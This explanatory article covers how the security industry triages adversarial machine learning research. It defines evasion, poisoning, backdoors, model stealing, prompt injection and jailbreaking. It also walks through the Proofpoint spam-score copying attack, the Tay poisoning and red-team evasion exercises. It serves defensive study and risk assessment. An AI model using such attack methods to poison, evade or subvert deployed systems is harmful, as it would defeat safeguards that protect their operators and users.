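# How the security industry turns adversarial machine learning research into threat intelligence

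## What attack papers prove and what threat intelligence has to say

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from patterns in example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots all work this way. The field covers attacks that exploit this dependence on data, rather than break-ins to the computers that run the system, which can happen with any software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field this way and reports more than 11,354 references on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024.

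No security team can act on eleven thousand papers, so defenders need triage, which means sorting findings by how urgently, if at all, they should act on them. Triage is awkward in this field because researchers mostly write to establish whether an attack is possible, while defenders want to know whether attackers will use it.

### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Black and white stickers on a road sign have caused an image classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) to mislabel the sign, and printed eyeglass frames have caused face recognition systems to misidentify the wearer.

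Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In a 2008 study, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, such as a small patch in an image, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants.

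Other attacks extract information. Model stealing, or model extraction, recovers details of a model's design or parameters, often from its answers to queries. Membership inference tests whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data.

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, introduced two more kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaking. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because applications combine their own instructions with text from less trusted sources in a single input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text is in a document or web page that the model reads, and the victim is often the user. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce content that its restrictions prohibit.

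Specialists disagree on how to classify these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues sort them by the type of system and by what the attacker wants, so model poisoning appears under three different numbers. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, objects that such overlaps make the taxonomy less useful to practitioners. It regroups the attacks by technical method into eleven types. Sorting by aim suits a researcher who asks which property of a system failed, but someone reading logs after an attack will probably see the method before the aim.

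### Threat models

Every attack depends on what the attacker can do. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The goal might be to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, extract private information or misuse the system. Access ranges from control over the training data or source code to only being able to send queries. Resources are time, money, computing power and, in practice, the number of attempts the attacker can make before somebody notices.

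Attack papers give the most prominence to how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the gradient, which is how much the output moves for each small change to the input, and use it to change the input in the most useful direction. An attacker without them has to estimate that direction by querying the model repeatedly, though Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A model that returns a confidence score ("93% malicious") reveals more per query than one that returns only a verdict. The attacker can also train a substitute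 model and attack that, hoping the result transfers to the real target.

White-box assumptions look unrealistic, but researchers have a good reason to make them, which is to test how a system holds up in the worst case. The field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones. A powerful attacker in a paper is therefore often a sign of careful method, but it is little help in predicting which attackers a defender will face next month.

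How realistic a black-box attack is depends on the target. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. That is fair for a cloud service that sells predictions to anyone with an account, but much less so for a network intrusion detector, which watches a company's traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker has no white-box access to a deployed detector, and that these systems are not built for outsiders to query either.

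*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a "standard" threat model in the research literature, under which a network counts as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of maliciously modified test items correctly. The paper adds that it remained unclear how this model applies to real deployments. The headline attack success rate is much the same measure taken from the attacker's side, so it is a share of test items, not of attackers, days in service or customers.

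### What a defender works with

Threat intelligence is analysed information about attackers and their methods that helps a defender decide what to do. NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from raw threat information, which becomes intelligence only after somebody has combined, interpreted or enriched it to give context for a decision.

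The smallest unit of threat intelligence is the indicator of compromise, an observable trace that suggests an attack has happened. Typical indicators are the internet address of a server that controls malicious software, the subject line of a fraudulent email, or a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. A security team can turn an indicator into a detection rule, the pattern or classifier that a security product uses to flag an attack. For example, a firewall with the suspicious address on its blocklist will refuse connections to it or raise an alert.

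Indicators become outdated because attackers can change an address or recompile a file. Attackers' habits tend to last longer, and defenders record them as techniques, which are named methods with numbered entries in a catalogue. The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains and describes as based on real-world observations. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines three related terms. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is how the attacker does it, such as copying stored credentials out of a computer's memory. A procedure is a specific implementation that somebody has seen in use.

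ATT&CK also has a rule about evidence that bears directly on triage. It draws mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports, but it can include research on new techniques if that research closely matches what attackers already commonly do. This filter seems sensible for ordinary computer networks, where a new paper can be compared with years of recorded intrusions. It is harder to apply to attacks that few people have seen outside a laboratory.

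Software flaws have a separate system, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which publicly numbers individual vulnerabilities so that, as the CVE Program's *Terminology* explains, different parties can discuss a specific flaw knowing they mean the same one. This works well for a bug in a program that loads model files but badly for evasion. Vassilev and colleagues find adversarial examples across many model designs and fields of application, so there is no single faulty component to number and patch.

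Indicators of compromise also work for AI systems, with similar gaps. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the hashes of four malicious model files that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Defenders can search for those files today. An ordinary hash only matches an exact copy, so the paper also discusses "fuzzy" hashes, which catch near matches too. Adversarial examples give defenders less to search for, because the attacker may make a new one for every attempt and the log might show only a wrong answer that looks like any other.

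The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. It collects alleged harms and near-harms, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a face recognition match. Neither case involved an attack, so the total should not be read as a count of attacks.

An organisation can also generate its own evidence by red teaming. A red team attacks its own organisation's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. NIST's glossary describes a red team as emulating what a potential adversary could do, partly to show which defences work. The term has become broader in AI, where Vassilev and colleagues' definition of red teaming includes any structured search for flaws, including undesirable behaviour that no attacker provoked.

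A paper shows that an attack can work under stated assumptions, but a defender also needs to know who would use it and against which systems, what resources it would take, how to detect it, and what to change. Johnson and colleagues ask that indicators be timely, relevant, accurate, specific and actionable. A good attack paper can be accurate without helping a defender judge whether the attack is relevant or decide what to do about it.

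### What a 90% success rate leaves out

Suppose a paper reports a 90% success rate against a classifier that sorts email attachments into malicious and harmless. (The paper and all the numbers in this example are imaginary.) The researchers took 1,000 malicious files that the classifier had caught, altered each one using the model's confidence scores, and got 900 past it.

A company runs the same classifier in its mail gateway. The attack can do harm there only if several conditions hold, and the paper measured one of them. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold.

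| Condition | Invented chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can reach the same model | 30% | 30% |
| The attacker gets feedback from it | 50% | 15% |
| The altered file fools the classifier (the paper's result) | 90% | 13.5% |
| The file passes the gateway's other filters | 40% | 5.4% |
| The file still works and gains the attacker something | 50% | 2.7% |

Reaching the model might mean buying the same product and hoping that the company runs the same version. Getting feedback is a separate problem, since the sender can't learn anything from a gateway that silently quarantines a message. The other filters might check the sender's reputation or open the attachment in an isolated machine. As for the last row, an altered file must still work. Vassilev and colleagues note that in security applications, methods borrowed from image recognition often produce infeasible examples.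 The attacker finds a set of measurements that would fool the model, but no functioning program has them.

So 90% has become 2.7%. The exact figure means nothing, but how it changes with the inputs is instructive. If the researchers improve their attack from 90% to 99%, the result rises to about 3%. If the vendor puts a free public demo of the classifier online and the chance of reaching it rises from 30% to 90%, the result triples to 8.1%. If every condition favours the attacker (90% for reach and for feedback, 80% for each of the last two rows), the result is 47%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from facts about the deployment, which the researchers had no way of knowing.

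The same paper can describe an attack that poses a negligible risk from most attackers and a serious one from a few. The 2.7% is an average over all attackers, most of whom fail at the first or second row and will go on failing. For the 15% who have both access and feedback, the chance of success per file is 90% × 40% × 50%, or 18%. Ten files give such an attacker an 86% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. They probably are not, since a filter that stops one file may well stop similar ones, so the real chance is probably lower than 86%, but the risk from these attackers is still serious.

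The table also doesn't show how often anyone tries these attacks. As the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains, NIST's guide to risk assessment has an analyst estimate separately how likely an attack is to start and how likely it is to do harm once started, then combine the two. The 2.7% belongs to the second estimate. The first depends heavily on what else the attacker could do, and talking an employee out of a password over the phone may be easier than attacking the model. There are also easier ways to evade a model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites an argument that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simple blind changes, with no knowledge of the model and no queries. The first two rows of the table don't apply to an attacker like that, and neither does the 90%, because the researchers measured a different method.

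In practice, analysts seldom have measurements to put in such a table. NIST's glossary entry *likelihood of occurrence* defines likelihood as a weighted factor based on subjective analysis. Someone still has to make that judgement, and few companies have the staff to do it for each paper.

Four kinds of groups do much of the work of selecting which attacks defenders should focus on. Some maintain catalogues. MITRE, for example, decides which techniques enter ATLAS, its counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Others publish ranked lists, such as the non-profit OWASP's LLM Top 10, which covers security risks in applications built on large language models. Research teams at security vendors choose which attacks their products should detect. In-house red teams choose which attacks to try on their own company's systems in the limited time they have.

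## 2014 to 2021: from attack papers to a shared matrix of techniques

Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft told the Enigma security conference in February 2021 that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. In that talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), he argued that companies gave little attention to the security of their models unless the model was part of a security product, and that most organisations that did worry about the problem didn't know how to begin. He partly blamed the research, whose tools and techniques often didn't fit business needs.

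### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

Much of the early evidence for this gap comes from one interview study, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. These were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were cybersecurity companies, and most of the others were in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, government and banking. The study left out startups and included only organisations with fairly mature machine learning, so it probably makes industry look better prepared than it was.

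Even in this group, 25 of the 28 organisations reportedly lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's results table has 22 of 25 because it leaves out three government organisations that didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The larger figure seems to count those three as lacking tools. The share is about the same either way (89% or 88%).

Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted these attacks. One analyst worried mainly about malware and spear phishing (fraudulent email aimed at a particular person) and found attacks on models "futuristic" by comparison. Those priorities may well have been sound for an organisation that received phishing emails every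 week and had never seen an adversarial example.

Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which of 11 kinds of attack would affect it most.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five others, including supply chain attacks and physical adversarial examples | 0 |

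The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so at least one entry is wrong. Each organisation had only one vote, so a zero doesn't mean that nobody feared that attack. Physical adversarial examples, such as stickers on road signs, resonated with interviewees but ranked low in the vote. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this was because the organisations had no cars or drones.

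Researchers had quite different priorities. According to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), the most popular threat models in the literature involved small changes to an input. This is the classic adversarial example, which got two votes.

Poisoning perhaps ranked first because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and a group of users deliberately taught it to post offensive messages. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. One financial technology company in the study mentioned Tay when explaining its fears about the financial tips its system gave to customers. The ranking therefore seems to reflect which attacks people had heard about and what their businesses stood to lose, more than estimates of how often attackers used each method.

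The study ended up with two requests for researchers that matter here. Kumar and colleagues wanted them to register new attacks in ATT&CK, so that analysts could see attacks on models and on ordinary computers in one place. They also wanted researchers to register vulnerabilities in a tracking system like CVE. When analysts read about a new attack, they mostly want to know "Is my organization affected by the attack?", and they had no way to scan their machine learning systems for an answer. (Later practitioner studies, among them *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), built on these interviews.)

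### Two attacks in the vulnerability records

By the end of March 2020, two attacks on machine learning had entries in vulnerability records, one covering an entire family of algorithms and the other a single email filter.

On 19 March the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, issued a broad note, VU#425163, about models trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, and it adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the items to be classified can force such a model to make arbitrary mistakes.

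Suppose a trained network gives an input *x* the label *y*. The attacker can find another input *x′* that differs from *x* by less than some small amount *ε* but gets a different label *y′*. This took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time in the cases CERT/CC knew of. In one of CERT/CC's examples, stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes during a test on a closed course.

The advisory gave defenders little to act on. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data and makes attacks harder but not impossible, and advised adding other protections around the model. It notified no vendors because the advisory was generic. Vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use, so a bank that read the advisory could not easily tell which of its products were affected.

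The severity score was no help either. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10, and the note's page displays a 0 beside a row of blank fields, which is evidently a placeholder. Spring and colleagues, three of whom had also written the note, tried to work out a real score. CVSS asks for a "reasonable worst case", and for an algorithm with countless uses the worst case is very bad:

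- An attacker could sometimes act over a network, automatically, without logging in and without any action by the user.
- A wrong classification could change the behaviour of the larger system around the model, such as a car.
- The car could crash.

The result was 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues thought this was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was the wrong tool. An analyst sorting a queue by these scores would have put the same flaw at the bottom or the top, depending on the score.

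They also asked whether the flaw should have a CVE number. It qualified under a literal reading of the CVE rules, and a single number would have covered every affected product because nobody knew a secure way to use the algorithm. Several people at CERT/CC still thought it would fit better as a general category of weakness. No one owns gradient descent, so no one is responsible for fixing it. A CVE number might also have had no practical effect, because a scanner can identify a web server's version and look up its known flaws, but no comparable scan existed for a vulnerable learning algorithm.

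The *ε* in the formal definition reflects a deeper disagreement between researchers and defenders about what a threat model is. Spring and colleagues observe that researchers in adversarial machine learning declare what the attacker can do, while defenders in operational security find out what attackers can do or have done. Researchers limit the attacker to small changes partly because this makes the mathematics tractable. But permissions on a real computer are often all or nothing, so an attacker who can change a file at all can usually change all of it and has no obvious reason to keep the change small.

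The second entry began at the hacker conference DerbyCon on 7 September 2019, when Will Pearce and Nick Landers gave a talk, *42* (2019), about how red teams could use machine learning. With the talk, they released code that targeted the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint. The AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019) quotes their description of the code. The product wrote its spam scores into email headers. Pearce and Landers collected these scores, trained a copy of the scoring model on them and used the copy to learn which emails would score well. The attack received its CVE entry on 30 March 2020, according to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020). Microsoft later referred to the first CVE for a machine learning component in a commercial system, apparently meaning this one.

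This attack resembles the one on the imaginary mail gateway described earlier, where the attacker's second hurdle was getting feedback from the model. Here the feedback came from bounce messages. In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint explained that a customer's mail servers could return messages sent to non-existent addresses with the scores still in the headers. It mainly recommended switching on a feature that rejects such messages earlier, though customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Both changes cut off the attacker's feedback without changing the model.

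Proofpoint also disputed how much the attack achieved. The copied model was one spam engine, which most customers ran alongside a newer one that updated in real time, and the copied score was an interim figure that the product did not use directly to block spam. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes. These points about deployment are relevant, and outside researchers could hardly have known all of them. But Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and its response includes no test of the attack against the two engines together.

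The CVE entry was much more useful to a defender than the CERT/CC note, because it named a product and led to a vendor's page with settings to change. It still fitted the CVE system badly. In MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the structured fields for product and version both contain "n/a", and the description gives the affected versions as "through 2019-09-08", a date one day after the talk. The severity score of 3.7 (low) is based on a small loss of confidentiality from the leaked scores and no loss of integrity from the bad emails that might get through as a result. Spring and colleagues had set integrity to "high" when they scored misclassification in general.

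For weaknesses that nearly all neural networks shared, analysts needed a catalogue organised by what attackers do. Kumar and colleagues had also asked for one.

### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

Microsoft and MITRE released that catalogue on 22 October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Eleven other organisations contributed: Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the security company Deep Instinct, the research company Two Six Labs, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The contributors came from a fairly small circle, which included Kumar and Anderson at Microsoft and Nathan VanHoudnos at Carnegie Mellon, who had helped to write the CERT/CC note.

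Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that the matrix was modeled on ATT&CK because security analysts already used ATT&CK widely and would not have to learn a new framework. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a survey in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security response.

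The matrix copied ATT&CK's layout, with tactics as column headings and techniques listed under them, and it also copied some of the techniques. MITRE's *advmlthreatmatrix initial release* prints techniques specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning and model stealing, in orange, and those taken directly from ATT&CK, such as phishing and the use of valid accounts, in white. Microsoft and MITRE included both kinds because they had found that attackers could use ordinary methods, machine learning methods or a combination. They kept ATT&CK's names for tactics but narrowed the meanings, so that "persistence" meant keeping a foothold in the machine learning part of a network.

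The first entries in the matrix lacked detection ideas and the names of groups known to use each technique, which are just as important for triage. Kumar and colleagues had praised ATT&CK for including both in each entry. The matrix entries described a method, sometimes with a link to a research paper, and defenders had to work out who might use it and how they would notice.

MITRE acknowledged some of these limits, warning that the matrix was not a way to prioritise risks and that the field had not agreed on defences. It was less careful with the evidence of need. Its release cited the interview study as finding that 25 of 28 organisations "did not know how to secure their ML systems", when the organisations had said that they lacked the right tools.

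Microsoft had a separate "bug bar" for triaging attacks on machine learning, and academics soon proposed their own ways to rank them. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) based severity scores on how security experts weighed the attributes of attacks. It also added attacks on models to a tool that maps possible routes through a company's network. This mapping is closer to what a defender needs than an attack success rate, because it accounts for how an attacker would reach the model. The scores still rested on expert opinion, as most did at the time, because there were so few attacks to count.

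### Who carried out the first recorded attacks

Microsoft promoted the matrix as based on real attacks, and said that it and MITRE had checked that the listed behaviours worked against production systems. The initial release came with seven case studies, only one of which involved people with hostile intent.

| Case study | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Twitter users acting together | Poisoned the chatbot through its conversations |
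| Clearview AI, a face recognition company | A security researcher | Got into a misconfigured code repository; no attack on a model |
| GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI | Machine learning researchers | Built a similar model from public information |
| Proofpoint | Two security researchers | Copied the spam-scoring model to find emails that scored well |
| An internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform | Microsoft's red team | Evasion |
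| A Microsoft product for running AI on local devices | Microsoft's red team | Evasion |
| A commercial face identification service | MITRE's red team | Evasion with a physical patch |

MITRE presented these cases as evidence that attacks were now appearing "in-the-wild", outside academic laboratories. In security that phrase usually suggests criminals or spies, but here it covers three red team exercises and three pieces of outside research. The rules for submitting new cases required a production, commercial system as the target and permission to share the information, but not a malicious attacker. GPT-2 is an odd choice even by those rules, because OpenAI had not yet released the full model when the researchers made their version.

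Tay is a weak basis for predicting more sophisticated attacks, because its attackers were ordinary Twitter users who didn't need gradients, a copy of the model or research papers. The incident may also have made poisoning the top concern in the interview study, so one embarrassing episode in 2016 probably shaped both what organisations feared and the evidence available for the first catalogue.

The exercises are still useful evidence of how an attack might unfold. In the Azure exercise, the red team used a valid account to find the model file and its training data. It then searched for adversarial examples offline and replayed them against the live service. An ordinary account was enough to get the white-box access that looks far-fetched when a paper assumes it. Similar experience led Anderson to tell his Enigma audience that access controls and permissions were still the most significant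 protection for machine learning systems. The exercises can't show how often real attackers would go to this trouble, and the release lists no public source for checking any of the three.

The catalogue also left out some details. Its Proofpoint case study reports that the researchers' emails received good scores from the real system, "hence bypassing it", but omits Proofpoint's objections that the score was only an interim one and that most customers ran a second engine. Later researchers adopted the catalogue's labels. Tidjon and Khomh (2022) drew on MITRE's database for a set of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios, a description that fits most of the first seven cases only in the sense that the target was real.

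MITRE's staff described the threat more cautiously than some of the launch publicity did. In an interview MITRE published about the matrix, its chief futurist, Charles Clancy, said that people often overstated the risks of AI and that AI typically wasn't the first avenue for adversaries. His colleague Mikel Rodriguez argued that defenders would make no progress by trying to imagine every possible attack, and should work from real incidents. Clancy hoped organisations would share such incidents with MITRE as a neutral party that could protect their privacy.

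In June 2021 the matrix became ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, with its own website. At launch, MITRE (2021) listed 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques (more specific versions of a technique) and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK, as did several of the techniques in the case studies. By October MITRE had added two case studies, but the numbers of tactics and techniques stayed the same.

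The stated standard of evidence had broadened by then. In the 2020 release, the stated rule was that "only known bad is listed". MITRE's *ATLAS* description lists three sources: real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research". Only one of the first seven ATLAS cases was a hostile attack, so MITRE could hardly have filled a matrix under ATT&CK's stricter rule for admitting research. MITRE did not add maturity levels until later, so an analyst reading the 2021 version had to open the case studies to find out whether anyone had used a technique in a real attack.

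## 2022 to 2024: practitioners compare academic threat models with deployed systems

In July 2022 Kathrin Grosse opened a seminar on the security of machine learning at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. She presented a survey of practitioners. When asked about securing their models, some had answered, "Why do so?" Participants from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. A week later the researchers Giovanni Apruzzese and Fabio Pierazzi discussed whether real attackers compute gradients, as white-box attackers do in papers.

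They looked for an answer in industry data and wrote a position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Their co-authors included people from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company where Hyrum Anderson now worked.

### A month of doubtful phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. That was weak evidence, because someone who reports a harm to the database rarely knows how an attacker prepared the input.

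They then obtained data from a well-known cybersecurity company that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave about 9,000 pages scores close to the boundary between "phishing" and "harmless", so human experts had to sort them.

The researchers studied these samples by hand to work out what had confused the detector. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. A small subset of the others used decades-old tricks that still worked against a modern model. The project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Nothing suggested that an attacker had computed gradients. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* summarises a later conference talk by Anderson and his co-author Kevin Roundy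 on 11 evasion tactics that phishers were using.

This is much better evidence than a search of news reports, but the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. Many academic attacks aim for the smallest change that flips the label, so pages made that way would probably have been among the 9,000. A more careful attacker could keep adjusting a page until the detector was confident that it was harmless, and the experts would never have seen it.

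People do attack machine learning models in practice. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, cite attackers who poisoned a malware detection system at the file-scanning service VirusTotal so that it flagged harmless files. Others got past the face recognition of the Chinese financial company Ant Group to impersonate its customers.

### Models inside larger systems

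Most attack papers test a model on its own. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* had criticised this practice in 2020. Ivan Evtimov and his co-authors, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, based the criticism on their examination of deployed systems with millions of users. Their access was unusually good, since they could see everything inside these systems.

The vulnerabilities practitioners found often came from ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model may be meant to reject invalid images while a second acts on those that pass. If the first model lets a bad image through, the second receives data unlike its training data, and its odd behaviour can reveal information that helps the attacker. Making either model more accurate doesn't fix the code that connects them.

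Evtimov and colleagues concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. In one experiment they cite, researchers made a car stop or leave its lane by projecting false stop signs and lane markings around a road. A defence that guarantees correct answers only for small changes to the input offers no protection against this attack.

The rest of the system can also help the defender. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with access to the code, architecture and parameters, so a system could stop answering after several suspicious inputs. On video, physical adversarial objects fooled the model in some frames but not others, so a rapidly changing answer might be a sign of an attack.

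Other software often depends on a model's outputs following a particular pattern, so teams had to keep old versions running beside new ones. Exploitable weaknesses therefore persisted for long periods, which can keep published attacks useful. Evtimov and colleagues found it quicker to put separate defences in front of the model than to change it.

The second case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including the repeated queries that a black-box attacker relies on. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach, so a 90% success rate reported against a deep learning model would apply, at best, to that layer alone. The final decision draws on several layers and takes time, so a spammer whose post disappears may not know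 which layer caught it, or even that a model was involved.

Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed all 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. The researchers had a fair reason, since companies rarely open their systems to outsiders and a realistic copy is hard to build. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the individual papers are sound and that the problem appears only when the papers are viewed together.

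Researchers studying security classifiers have also had trouble reproducing real conditions. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One such mistake is training a malware detector on samples newer than those used to test it, which makes the detector look better than it would be in use. The results of attacking such a detector may not apply to a commercial one.

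### The access that papers assume and the access that companies give

Even the basic labels for an attacker's knowledge were unreliable. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a paper by Shan and colleagues in which a "white-box" attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters but not its training data. Hui and colleagues give almost exactly the same knowledge to an attacker they call "gray-box". An analyst who sorts papers by these labels would classify the two differently.

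In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners directly what outsiders could access. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, so the sample covers the small firms that Microsoft's 28 interviews left out.

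The questionnaire covered poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and property inference, which uses a model's parameters to work out sensitive facts about its training data. Grosse and colleagues took the usual assumptions for each attack from literature surveys and compared them with the access respondents said they gave third parties. The table separates white-box from black-box evasion because the answers differed so much.

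| Attack | What papers assume | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 13 of 16 papers alter 10–30% of the training data; the other 3 alter more | 6.6% make their training data public; fewer than 10.7% take 10–30% of it from public sources |
| Backdoor | 20 of 32 papers alter 10–30% of the training data | 4.7% give access to both training data and model inputs |
| Evasion, white-box | Access to the parameters and inputs | 4.1% give both |
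| Evasion, black-box | 8 of 11 papers need 100–1,000 queries | 34.6% give the necessary access; 4.8% set a query limit in that range |
| Model stealing | 25 of 40 papers need 100–100,000 queries | 35.3% give access to queries and outputs; 12.2% set a limit in that range |
| Membership inference | Queries and outputs | 37.3% give both |
| Property inference | Access to the parameters | 4.8% give it |

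Access tended to be all or nothing. About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders submit queries and see the results but gave no other access, and 25.1% gave no access. The percentages are shares of all 271 respondents, a quarter of whom skipped at least one of the main access questions.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often overestimate what attackers can do. They also found that all six attacks were possible somewhere in the sample, and they call for defences against each one. The figures support both conclusions. An attack that is possible against only 4% of deployed models is a poor default assumption, but it would still threaten many models if the same share held across industry.

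The query numbers need a more careful comparison, because an attack that takes 500 queries also works on any model with a higher limit. In the survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, 4.8% allowed 100 to 1,000, 8.5% set a higher limit and 15.6% set none. The rest didn't answer. An attack that takes 1,000 queries would therefore fit about 24% of the models, and one that takes 100 would fit about 29%. Despite the large mismatch in the table at 100 to 1,000 queries, researchers who cut their attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would gain only five percentage points. Attacks that take fewer than 100 queries could fit up to another 15.5% of the models, but most papers don't study them.

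The poisoning figures are even harder to interpret. Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data from public sources as a stand-in for the share that an attacker could alter. The share an attacker could alter is probably much lower, because someone who edits a few web pages controls a tiny part of what a company collects from the web. However, 48.1% of respondents took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data. An attacker could plant a backdoor in such a model without touching the company's data, and 12 of the 32 backdoor papers had studied this route.

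The survey may also understate access in general. Its questions separated the public from people "within a company", which included clients as well as employees. A criminal who signed up as a paying customer or stole an employee's password would therefore count as an insider. The red team in Microsoft's Azure exercise got in with an ordinary account, yet a company open to the same attack could truthfully have told Grosse that the public had no access to its model.

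Respondents' knowledge of security made no measurable difference to how much access they gave. Grosse and colleagues suspect that the business model or the application matters more, which seems plausible, since a company that sells predictions has to accept queries whatever its security team thinks. This suggests that an analyst doing triage would learn more from asking what a product is for than from asking how well its developers understand attacks.

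### The cheapest route

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the gap between papers and practice in economic terms. Any attack can succeed if the attacker has enough resources, so a defence can only increase the resources required. Real attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources to reach their goal, and sensible defenders prepare for the most likely threats. If an old trick gets a phishing page past the detector, the phisher has no reason to learn gradient-based methods, and the defender should deal with that trick first.

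Researchers mostly measured an attacker's effort in queries. In the 2021 MLSEC anti-phishing contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first to submit and needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal whose page will be online for a day or two might well prefer the third-placed team's method, even though it took more queries.

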